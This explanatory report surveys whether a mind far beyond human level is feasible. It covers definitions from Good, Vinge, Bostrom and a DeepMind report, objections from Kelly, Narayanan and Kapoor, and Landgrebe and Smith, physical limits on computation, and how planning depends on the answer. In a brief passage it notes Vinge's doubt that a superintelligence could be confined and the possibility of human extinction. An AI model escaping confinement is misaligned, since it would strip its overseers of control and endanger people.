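# Whether Strong Superintelligence Is Feasible, and What the Answer Changes in Plans That Depend on It

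## What "strong superintelligence" means and how a plan can depend on it

A strong superintelligence would be a mind far more capable than the best humans, and than large groups of experts, at nearly every mental task. It would think both better and faster than people. People usually contrast it with weak superintelligence, a mind of ordinary human quality that runs much faster than a human brain. Nobody has built a strong superintelligence, and people disagree about whether anyone could.

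The disagreement has become practical. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes how human-level AI went within about a decade from far-fetched speculation to something many of the largest AI organisations hope to build in the next decade. A charity or ministry that expects AI far beyond human level by 2045 has reason to plan differently from one that expects never to see it.

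### Where the idea comes from

In the first well-known definition of the idea, the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) described an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design better machines, which would in turn design even better ones. His definition compares the machine with a single clever person and does not distinguish between thinking faster and thinking better.

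Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, distinguished weak from strong superhumanity in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Given some years of their own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely find a way out. Vinge called this kind of mind "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would require more than speed. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for what the dog would experience as a thousand years, would produce any human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence had pictured only the weak kind.

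The dog analogy makes it plausible that speed alone does not lift one sort of mind to the level of another. But it does not establish that any mind exceeds humans the way humans exceed dogs, because humans may already have crossed a threshold (language, writing, general reasoning) that dogs have not.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes "the best human brains" in almost every field, and he counted wisdom, social skills and creativity in science among those fields. Most later writers use this definition. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are bad at much that any individual does easily, such as holding a real-time conversation.

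In August of that year, Bostrom posted a draft FAQ that distinguished weak from strong superintelligence much as Vinge had, using the same example of a dog, and added that the distinction might not be clear-cut. A correspondent asked whether a superintelligence could do anything that billions of humans could not do with enough time. Bostrom replied that in principle it could not, because if the superintelligence is computable, people could simulate it step by step. In the later FAQ, Bostrom (2003) makes the same point with the example of a human who lives a very long time, makes no errors and has enough scrap paper.

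What is possible "in principle" there can be impossible in practice. The 2003 FAQ cites estimates of the brain's processing power that range from 10^14 to 10^17 instructions per second. A person working through one instruction a second on paper would need about three million years on the lowest estimate, and about three billion on the highest, to reproduce one second of one brain's activity. So "better in quality" can mean that a mind has thoughts humans will never reach in the time they have. Bostrom settled on roughly this view, and judged it least misleading to call such minds qualitatively superior.

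He also offered a way to distinguish better thinking from better schooling. A gifted child from ancient Rome who was raised today would learn what everyone else learns, because modern people know far more than Romans did but don't have better minds. Strong superintelligence requires a better mind, so no amount of education would let a present-day adult in a society of superintelligences catch up with them.

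Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* replaced the pair with three forms, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it does best on tasks that split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, whether or not it is faster at the ones they can do. The guide illustrates the difference between speed and numbers with the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one person would.

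The book therefore includes groups, which Bostrom had excluded in 1998, but only if they meet a high standard. A collective superintelligence must vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains, according to the definition that the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, takes from the book. No existing company or research field comes close. Bostrom also argued that any of the three forms could eventually build the others, so all three have the same indirect reach even though they differ in what they can do directly. This holds only if a speed or collective superintelligence can invent a better kind of mind, which is a large part of what is in dispute.

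The wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of the early debate about AI risk took place, classifies superintelligences by origin. It calls one "strong" if its design does not copy the architecture of the human brain, and "weak" if it develops out of humans, for instance from a scanned and simulated brain. A simulated human brain that its makers had improved until no ordinary person could follow its reasoning would be weak by the wiki's definition but strong by Bostrom's. This report always uses "strong" in Bostrom's sense, and also requires that the mind surpass large groups of experts.

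### How high the bar stands

Comparisons with "the best human brains" are vague. The most concrete recent attempt to set a level is in the Google DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and ASI (artificial superintelligence) for one that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are each superhuman in only one domain, so neither qualifies as ASI. The Legg-Hutter score underlies both terms. It is a theoretical measure of intelligence as average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. The scale is continuous and doesn't mark where superintelligence begins, so Genewein and colleagues had to choose a threshold.

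Under this definition, an ASI must reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and culture of 2010. Such a group is the size of an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The definition fixes a date because human performance rises as tools improve. A group free to use any technology could build an ASI and give it the problem, so no system could ever beat the group. A system that matches human experts across a broad range of tasks, without exceeding them, falls between the two definitions and has no name of its own.

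The bar is very high, but it depends only on results, not on how a system gets them. If the group has 30,000 members, ten years of their work comes to 300,000 expert-years. A single mind of human quality running a thousand times faster than a brain would need three centuries to do that much thinking, and one running a million times faster would need under four months. It is doubtful that one mind working alone could equal the work of 30,000 different specialists. But Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances working in parallel, so on some problems speed and numbers might clear the bar without any improvement in the quality of thought.

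The difference between a better mind and a million fast copies of an ordinary one matters a good deal for feasibility, because evidence that computers can copy and speed up human-quality thinking is not yet evidence that they can produce a better kind of thinking. The difference hardly matters to someone who just needs a hard problem solved, if either could solve it.

### Four questions that people run together

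"Is strong superintelligence feasible?" can mean any of these:

1. Can such a mind exist at all?
2. Can people build one?
3. Will it come in time for a given plan?
4. Could it do the particular thing that the plan needs?

The first question is about logic, physics and the theory of computation, and some critics answer no because they consider the concept incoherent. The second depends on methods, money and materials, and on whether anyone chooses to go ahead. The answer to the third is a date, and the answer to the fourth depends far more on the task than on the mind.

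Vinge argued that if the Singularity (his name for the arrival of superhuman intelligence and the runaway progress after it) can happen, it will. He reasoned that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids it merely lets somebody else get there first. This is a serious argument, but it assumes, without defense, that each step brings enough advantage to justify its expense. If the route to strong superintelligence runs through a long stretch of expensive work with little to show, rivals may all stop.

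Forecasts of the date have a poor record as well. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong, but his error about the date did not weaken his argument that such a machine is possible. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Bostrom, who made the case in 1998 for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, separated feasibility from timing when he wrote about computer hardware. He noted that studies of physical feasibility show at best what will happen if people want it to happen, but not when it will happen.

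On the fourth question, Genewein and colleagues say that an ASI would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because physics and computational complexity limit every system. They also think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts collectives of AI systems, but say that nobody can reliably forecast today where the ceiling lies or how fast AI will approach it. These claims are compatible because they answer different questions.

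The chance that a plan gets what it needs also falls with each uncertain condition it depends on. Someone might be 95 per cent sure that strong superintelligence can exist, 80 per cent sure that people could build it if so, 50 per cent sure that it would then come in time, and 50 per cent sure that it could then do the required job. The chance that the plan gets what it needs is then 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 19 per cent. These numbers are invented, but anyone who holds views like these and plans as if the chance were 95 per cent is making a mistake.

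### What could happen instead

A plan that cannot count on strong superintelligence may still count on something less. Four outcomes cover most of the ground.

| Outcome | What it means |
|---|---|
| AI levels off near human level | AI systems match typical people, or good experts, at most mental tasks and get no better in kind, though they may become cheap and plentiful |
| Substantially higher individual intelligence | Single minds, AI or human, are clearly more capable than today's best individuals but fall short of strong superintelligence |
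| Substantially higher collective intelligence | Groups of people, AI systems or both solve problems clearly beyond today's best groups, even if no single member is exceptional |
| Strong superintelligence | A mind far surpasses the best humans and large expert groups at nearly all mental tasks, in quality as well as speed |

These can overlap. Individual AI systems might level off near human level while large, well-organised groups of them go on improving. Genewein and colleagues list the formation of such groups as one of four possible routes to ASI. An AI system that is near human level overall can also be far above people at some tasks and below them at others. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things already.

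Vinge listed four routes to superhuman minds, not all of which depend on AI: computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of human intelligence. He thought that amplifying human intelligence would very likely be easier than building an artificial mind from nothing, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans.

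Weak superintelligence is hard to classify because it greatly increases individual capability when time limits the work, but adds nothing when the work needs an idea that no human-quality mind would reach.

### Tool, danger or deadline

Suppose a foundation has enough money for a 25-year programme to breed a perennial wheat, which farmers would not have to resow each year. A trustee proposes postponing the work until AI can do it.

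The trustee's plan uses strong superintelligence as a tool, and it works only if the answer to all four questions is yes. A foundation that read Good in 1965 and put off its research until the end of the century to wait for superintelligence would have lost 35 years. The fourth question is also a problem, because wheat takes a season to grow however clever the breeder is. The programme may not even need strong superintelligence. Cheap AI systems at the level of a good plant geneticist might be enough, and a plan that relied on them would assume much less.

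Now suppose that the foundation, while it waits, invests the money in companies that are trying to build the AI. A system able to outthink an entire research field could do great harm, so part of the budget goes to safeguards. Spending on safeguards requires less certainty that strong superintelligence will arrive than postponing research does. A 5 per cent chance is far too low to justify postponing research, but it may be enough to justify paying for protection. Systems well below strong superintelligence might also cause harm, so proof that strong superintelligence is impossible would not make the safeguards pointless.

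The early literature treats superintelligence both as a tool and as a danger. Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In his most quoted sentence, he called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. Vinge kept that condition when he quoted the sentence, but he doubted that anyone could confine such a machine and counted human extinction among the possible results. A foundation that wants the tool has reason to spend money on hastening its arrival, while one that fears the danger has reason to spend money on slowing it.

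The foundation might instead reject the trustee's proposal and start breeding now with human staff, while still expecting strong superintelligence around 2045. The forecast then works as a deadline. A line of crosses that would yield its first usable seed in 2050 seems wasted, because by then an AI that breeds far better would have taken over, so the foundation funds varieties that could reach farmers by 2035. This choice depends mostly on the date and much less on how far the AI eventually exceeds human level. If strong superintelligence hasn't arrived by 2045, the foundation will have some modest early varieties and will be about twenty years late in starting the slow crosses.

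## Whether a mind far above the human level is possible at all

The usual argument that a mind far above the human level could exist doesn't depend on knowing when or how one could be built. Brains are physical objects, and some of them have general intelligence, so physical objects can have it. Evolution built those brains under tight limits on energy, skull size and the speed of nerve cells, and machines are not subject to these limits. It would therefore be an odd coincidence if the human level were the highest possible.

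Few people reject the premise about brains. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, observes that every organ of the body appears to be a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, and he sees no reason to exempt the brain. He allows that engineers may be unable to reproduce the brain if something nonphysical steers it, as Descartes believed. He has sympathy for some weaker forms of dualism about consciousness but finds little evidence for this one. Because he measures intelligence purely by behaviour, his argument doesn't depend on whether a machine would really understand or feel anything. Behaviour is also what matters to a foundation that wants a machine to breed perennial wheat.

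Human brains had to fit through a birth canal and run on the food people could find, whereas a data centre can fill a building and draw as much power as a town. Brain cells also pass signals far more slowly than electronic circuits do, and natural selection favoured leaving surviving offspring rather than skill at proving theorems. Chalmers expects any enhanced brain that keeps a biological core to keep some of these limits, so he suspects that brain enhancement would be at best a first stage towards much higher intelligence.

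A bigger or faster brain would achieve more only if the ordinary brain's limits were holding it back. People run short of memory and attention, and almost nobody can multiply two twelve-digit numbers in their head. Differences in ability between people also have large effects. Chalmers gives the example of Alan Turing, whose extra ability as a designer made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. And humans are the first species on Earth to build a technological civilisation, so they probably have little more than the minimum intelligence it takes. Minds more intelligent than ours are therefore very likely possible, though the coincidence argument doesn't establish how much more intelligent they could be.

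### From the human level to far above it

Chalmers argued in three steps that there is a great deal of room above the human level, not just some. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. Each step assumes that nothing, such as a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest, stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others.

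He supports the first step in two ways. First, if the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves, and that simulation would be AI. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He acknowledges that evolution may have needed enormous luck, which would weaken the second argument. Humans would find themselves on a planet where evolution had that luck, however rare such planets are. Their existence therefore proves that general intelligence is possible, but it is poor evidence that general intelligence is easy to produce.

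The next step depends on how the first AI comes about. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction does not obviously qualify because, as he points out, doing it better does not produce smarter children. Brain emulation may not qualify either, since a more accurate copy of a brain need not be more intelligent. Machine learning probably does, because developers can improve the algorithm or extend the training. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, which makes this step easier to accept now than it was in 2010.

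The argument depends mainly on its last step, which relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, then after 49 generations the newest system is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. If returns diminish, so that the first gain is 10 per cent, the next 5, the next 2.5 and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting point, however many generations follow. The first two steps are compatible with either result.

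Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, although he finds the thesis plausible. Another worry is that humans are at a local peak, where every small change reduces intelligence. He replies that the space of possible minds has so many dimensions that there are many routes off it, and that a designer can also jump directly to a promising design some distance away. He also admits that the argument depends on how intelligence is measured, because it can succeed on one scale and fail on a logarithmic version of the same scale. It is hard to say what "a hundred times as intelligent" would mean on any scale. The existence question does not depend on the third step, because a vastly more capable mind could be possible even if no chain of designers would ever arrive at it.

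### What computers have that brains lack

There are also more concrete reasons to expect that intelligence above the human level is possible. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow as computers get more powerful.

| Advantage | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Input and output speed | A language model can take in several books within seconds |
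| Internal processing speed | More computing power buys faster thinking, or more lines of thought side by side |
| Working memory and memorisation | A system can keep far more in view than a person can, and today's systems already memorise large parts of the internet |
| Independence from hardware | A system can move to a faster or more efficient computer, perhaps even while it is running |
| Exact copying | Operators can duplicate a system together with everything it has learned, and can stop and restart it at will |
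| Shared experience | Copies can pass on what they learn in raw form, without first putting it into words |

Copying may be the strangest of these. If one system spends a year learning to breed wheat, its owners can run ten thousand copies with the same experience as soon as they can pay for the hardware.

Most items on the list concern speed and numbers, and could turn a mind of human quality into a weak superintelligence or a huge workforce. Memory is the most likely exception, because a chemist who could keep every published reaction in mind at once might notice connections that no living chemist would, and it would be odd to call that merely thinking faster.

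Brains also have advantages. Genewein and colleagues note that analogue hardware could in principle use less energy. They also discuss N. Lawrence's argument that people must form deep models of the world and of one another because they process far more information than they can take in or pass on. Machines with much wider channels may not need such models, and so may never form them. Training on human writing seems to give machines at least some human abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues leave open whether it gives them enough.

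### A scale whose top nobody can reach

The Legg-Hutter score, the weighted average over all computable tasks, allows a more formal answer. Each task is a small world, generated by a computer program, that responds to what an agent does and hands out rewards. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given task. Then:

score of an agent = sum, over all computable tasks, of 2^(−K) × the total reward the agent can expect in that task

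A task with a ten-bit description therefore counts about a thousand times as much as one with a twenty-bit description.

Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI, an imaginary agent with the highest possible average score. AIXI begins by treating every computable world as a possible description of its surroundings, and gives simpler worlds a higher probability. After each observation it updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising beliefs on evidence. It then picks the action that leads to the most long-run reward, averaged over all the worlds according to their current probability. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because it seeks information when, and only when, it expects the information to increase its later reward. A specialist can still beat it at a particular task.

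Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out its calculation. AIXI would have to consider every possible program, including those that run forever, and Turing proved that no general method can identify all of those. Programmers can write approximations that improve with more computing power, but in the brute-force versions that power has to grow very rapidly to produce steady gains in intelligence. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory with thermodynamics, which does not immediately provide a recipe for a modern engine.

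If human behaviour is computable, then a person has a Legg-Hutter score, and it is lower than AIXI's. The same person with a perfect memory for numbers would score somewhere in between, because they would do better at some tasks and no worse at the rest. This is close to a proof that intelligence, in this formal sense, continues above the human level.

This does not prove that anyone can build a system near the top, or that the gap matters in practice. The score averages over all computable worlds, most of which have nothing to do with ours, and each simple puzzle counts for far more than any one complicated problem. A system could therefore score much higher by mastering puzzles that no hospital or ministry will ever face. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge this objection and reply that one could count only tasks of present or future human interest, but a strict restriction would invalidate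 many of the theory's guarantees.

### Many kinds of intelligence

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) denies that intelligence has a single scale. He compares the usual picture of intelligence with the old "ladder" of evolution, on which fish stand below reptiles and reptiles below mammals. A more accurate chart is a disc that spreads out from the earliest life, with every living species on the rim. He thinks minds also vary in many directions. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and nobody has a scientific way to rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

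Strong superintelligence means being far better than the best people at nearly every mental task, which doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. If one mind is better than another at chemistry, law, poetry and remembering where acorns are buried, it is ahead however anyone weights the four, because weights matter only when each mind is better at some of the tasks.

Chalmers also restated his argument without the word "intelligence". This version requires two abilities. The first, such as programming, must help a system create other systems with more of that ability. The second, such as doing science, must be something people care about and must rise with the first. Whether the second rises with the first is an open question in each case, though Chalmers finds it more plausible for science than for happiness.

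Kelly's point about trade-offs is harder to answer. He expects no general-purpose mind to outperform specialists, just as a Swiss army knife does many jobs but none of them very well. He notes that machines as a class beat any human at running, lifting and precision cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. But trade-offs apply within a fixed budget of size, cost and energy. A Swiss army knife as big as a workshop could hold a full-size version of every tool, and a large computer system could similarly contain thousands of specialists plus a program that picks the right one for each job. Kelly accepts that collections of artificial minds will exceed us in many dimensions, which is a good part of what his opponents need for their argument. He could still be right that nobody will manage to join the specialists into one working system.

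He also argues that very human-like thought, at human speed, requires very human-like tissue. Any computer can imitate any other given unlimited time and memory, but real computers have limited amounts of both. This is a reason to expect machine minds to differ from ours, as he does, but it doesn't bear on whether they would be worse.

Finally, Kelly asks why humans could not already be at the maximum, given that every other physical quantity seems to be finite. Intelligence is probably finite too, but its limit could be anywhere. His own squirrel example counts against the idea that humans have reached it, since it shows that even a small brain can outperform ours on at least one dimension.

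If Kelly is right, "human-level AI" is as meaningless as "superhuman AI", because both terms assume that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. That would not rule out very capable machines. Kelly expects many kinds of them, outside our experience but not necessarily "above" it, and he offers no evidence of a limit just above human ability.

### People and their tools

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that presents AI as a "normal technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that superintelligence as usually conceived is incoherent. They share Kelly's doubts about a single scale, but their main objection is that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. Humans owe their power to technology. Modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's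 climate. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as one more tool, so they think an AI system should be compared with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which the system would be more intelligent than those people.

People working with an AI system can hardly lose a comparison with the system alone, because if they are free to accept its answer every time, they will do at least as well even if they contribute nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that in chess the human partner can hardly do better than defer to the system.

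Genewein and colleagues consider a definition that avoids the problem: a system is an ASI if adding a large group of humans makes virtually no difference to its performance. This definition is coherent, and chess programs come close to meeting it within chess. Narayanan and Kapoor think few other tasks resemble chess, because superhuman speed rarely matters and because chance limits everybody in areas such as forecasting. They may be right, but their objection is then about particular tasks rather than the definition itself.

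The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast AI progress, answered them at length in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It borrows a parody by Garfinkel and colleagues, who used the standard objections to superintelligence to "prove" that no machine can be larger than a human. Size, like intelligence, has many dimensions, so it is unclear whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person. A person and the train they are standing on are also, in a sense, larger together than either alone. But a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Likewise, Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, even though there may be no answer to whether he was cleverer than Einstein.

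The parody rebuts the claim that nobody can compare things that vary in many ways, but it doesn't show that a machine's mind could ever be as far above ours as Mozart's was above a shrew's.

The AI Futures Project also sees no reason why performance should stop at the human level. No field has a single human level, since the best person in a village of a hundred loses to the best in a city of a million, who loses to the best in the world. Treating the current champion as the ultimate limit would be like seeing that the fastest human runs at 25 miles per hour and deciding that this must be the speed of light. This is persuasive against a ceiling exactly at the human best, but a succession of slightly better champions is weak evidence that much better performance is possible. The running comparison suggests a better argument, which is that sprinters may well be close to the limit for a human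 body, but cars went past them because they work differently.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. They do not rule out human-level AI, and they propose no limit above that level.

### Systems that mathematics cannot capture

A much more radical objection implies that AI will stop well short of the human level. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend the thesis of their monograph *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They are strict materialists who argue that computers can only execute mathematical models, and that nobody will ever have an adequate model of a human being. They class people as complex systems, which evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings, behave differently in different contexts and have no stable set of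 possible states.

The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following a single case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the work of Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who gets one good round and one bad one is left with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original stake, a loss of about 5 per cent a round. Over time nearly every player's wealth shrinks towards zero, so the average over all players is a very poor guide to a single player's prospects.

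The gamble follows simple rules, but Landgrebe and Smith warn that real complex systems are not so regular. They point out that machine learning guarantees good results only when new data come from the same distribution as the training data, and human life keeps producing situations outside that distribution.

An obvious reply is that brains are physical and physics is computable. Under the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a universal computer (strictly, a quantum one) could simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith answer that this principle is a conjecture, and that simulating a brain would require the exact equations and starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, along with the brain's surroundings. They also argue that even a perfect simulation would follow only one path of one brain and would not predict an open environment.

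The point about particles is a good objection to any plan to copy a particular brain atom by atom. The point about paths is weak, because a living brain also follows only one path and cannot predict an open environment, yet it is intelligent. Chalmers's emulation argument needs only a system that behaves roughly as people do, not a prediction of what a given person will do next. Nobody knows how coarse such a simulation could be.

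The human brain is the main difficulty for Landgrebe and Smith's argument. They say that it responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they define intelligence as this ability. Evolution produced the brain without a mathematical model, so they need to show that engineers, unlike evolution, can build only what they can model. They could reply that a trained network is a model of a fixed sample of data. This is a fair criticism of a system that stops learning when its training ends, but a weaker one of a system that keeps learning. The theory of ideal agents does not supply a general barrier either. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI's guarantees do not require the world to be ergodic or to stay the same, although AIXI is uncomputable and so is not an example of a working machine.

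Landgrebe and Smith also attack the evidence from benchmarks. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not consistently solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. It also found signs that some of the solutions had been in models' training data. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad tests do not prove that the ability is missing, but they predict that machines will fail on sequences absent from their training material.

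Some recent AI work in mathematics counts against this prediction. Genewein and colleagues list, among other AI results, a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the advantage of quantum computers. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A system can't memorise the proof of an unproved conjecture. But mathematics is one of the tidiest subjects, and the objection is strongest for untidy things such as conversation and practical know-how.

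If Landgrebe and Smith are right, human-level AI is impossible too, so whether AI has a ceiling just above human level is irrelevant. Their argument does not limit minds in general, however. A brain can grow without anyone having a model of it, so the argument does not rule out a biological brain far more capable than ours.

### Arguments from logic

Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic contains a true statement that the system cannot prove. The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, used such results to argue that human thought is more than computation. In the simplest form of the argument, a computer that proves theorems is a formal system, so there is a true statement it cannot prove. A mathematician who understands Gödel's theorem can see that this statement is true, so the mathematician is not that computer.

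But the mathematician can see this only by knowing that the system is consistent, and nobody is in a position to know that about a system as complicated as a human mind or a program that matches one. Chalmers, who has argued elsewhere that the objection fails, also gives a reply that grants Penrose's view of the brain. Penrose believes the brain is a mechanical system that relies on quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce. If he is right, engineers could build devices that use the same processes.

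So this argument would rule out human-level AI on ordinary computers, but not on every kind of hardware. It also gives no reason why a mind that uses the right physics should stop at the human level. It affects the theory of AIXI, whose guarantees apply to the real world only if that world is computable. Gödel's theorem also limits any AI that runs on algorithms, but a mind that is far from knowing everything can still know much more than we do.

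Another argument, from the theory of computation, is that intelligence cannot exceed the human level. Logicians rank unsolvable problems by how far they lie beyond the reach of computers. The first level includes the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops. The second level is a class called Σ2, which includes determining whether a program stops for only finitely many of its possible inputs. In this argument, minds are systems that keep changing as they interact with the world, which makes them formally more powerful than ordinary computers. Human intelligence is at or below the level of Σ2, and superintelligence is above it. Some problems within Σ2 grow in difficulty faster than any computable function, so even exponential growth in computing power would not enable a machine to solve them, let alone reach superintelligence.

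This definition of superintelligence is flawed because a mind can do far better than people at the tasks people face without being able to solve a higher class of problems. A ten-year-old laptop and the largest supercomputer can solve the same class of problems if time and memory are unlimited, yet the supercomputer is far more powerful. Two minds could likewise both lie within Σ2 and differ in ability as much as a toddler and a research institute.

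An upper bound of Σ2 on human thought also does not rule out human-level AI. The argument would count against human-level AI only if people actually reached that bound, because ordinary computers cannot solve even the first-rung problems in general. There is no sign that people can solve them in general either.

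## What physics and computation allow

Every computer, including a brain, uses energy, takes up space and passes signals between its parts. Physics limits all three, so every mind has some ceiling. How much the ceiling matters depends on how far above the human level it lies.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and the computer resets it to 0. The cell could be in two states before the reset and can be in only one afterwards. The basic laws of physics never merge two different states into one, so the difference has to survive somewhere, and it ends up in the surroundings as heat. The minimum is:

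energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, erasing one bit requires about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. A colder computer needs less energy per bit, but on a warm planet, refrigerating it takes at least as much energy as the lower temperature saves.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second at Landauer's minimum energy per erasure. Comparing this with real computing requires converting erasures into arithmetic operations. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, assumes about ten erasures for each operation on 8-bit numbers. Two such numbers go in and one comes out, which loses eight bits, and intermediate steps lose a little more. On that assumption,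 20 watts could power about 7 × 10^20 operations a second.

The brain seems to do far less than Landauer's limit allows. Forethought puts a human's lifetime learning at 10^24 operations, or about 10^15 a second over 30 years, which is within the range cited in Bostrom's FAQ. Today's chips manage about 10^13 operations per joule, so on the brain's 20 watts they would do 2 × 10^14 a second, a fifth of the brain's estimated rate. On these figures, the brain is about 700,000 times less efficient than the limit allows, and chips are about three million times less efficient. But estimates for the brain vary a thousandfold, so nobody can be sure whether brains or chips are more efficient.

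The real gap may be smaller, because an ordinary circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers contains hundreds of logic gates, and most of them discard information. But Landauer's limit applies only to erasure, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to undo each step, could in principle go below it. Such a computer would run slowly and need a lot of extra memory.

### Speed, memory and size

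Bremermann's limit caps how fast matter can compute. In quantum mechanics, a system needs energy to change quickly from one distinguishable state to another. A mass m contains energy mc², so it can process at most mc²/h bits a second, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. That is about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second per kilogram, more than 10^30 times the brain's rate. To reach this limit, a computer would have to use its entire mass as energy for computation. A kilogram of matter converted to energy in a one-litre box would be radiation at hundreds of millions of degrees, so heat will constrain real computers long before they approach Bremermann's limit.

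The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a similar cap on memory. A sphere can hold at most about 2.6 × 10^43 bits multiplied by its mass in kilograms and its radius in metres. For an object the size and weight of a brain, that is about 2 × 10^42 bits. A brain has perhaps 10^15 connections between its cells, so even at several bits each it stores less than a trillion-trillionth of what the bound allows. The bound does prove that any given piece of hardware has a maximum intelligence, because hardware that can be in only finitely many states can run only finitely many programs. But we can't infer from the bound how high that maximum is.

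The speed of light is a more practical constraint, because it limits how large a single fast mind can be. If a signal takes about 10 milliseconds to cross a brain, light travels 3,000 kilometres in the same time. A continent-sized mind that thought at the speed of a brain could therefore send signals between its parts as quickly as a brain does. A mind running a million times faster would have only 10 nanoseconds, in which light travels three metres. If it queried a data centre 1,500 kilometres away, the answer would take nearly three hours of its own time to arrive.

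Energy use further limits speed. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, a million-fold speed-up needs 10^21, which takes 100 megawatts on today's chips. The machine could be only three metres across, and nobody could cool that much power in that space. A thousand-fold speed-up needs only 100 kilowatts, and the machine can be three kilometres wide. So a weak superintelligence a thousand times faster than a person seems to have modest physical requirements, while one a million times faster would need much more efficient chips. A larger system can still think quickly, but only as a group of fast minds that exchange messages.

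### How much room is left

Forethought estimates how much room for improvement remains in terms of orders of magnitude of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude left | How Forethought gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 12 | Training methods compared with human learning, plus better data and algorithms |
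| Chips of the present kind | About 2 | An estimate by the research group Epoch that a 200-fold gain is possible |
| Chips near Landauer's limit | About 6, including those 2 | Today's 10^13 operations per joule against a possible 3 × 10^19 |
| More chips, powered from Earth | About 5 | AI's share of electricity up 100-fold, and energy capture up 3,000-fold with solar power |
| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | About 14, including those 5 | A further billionfold increase in energy |

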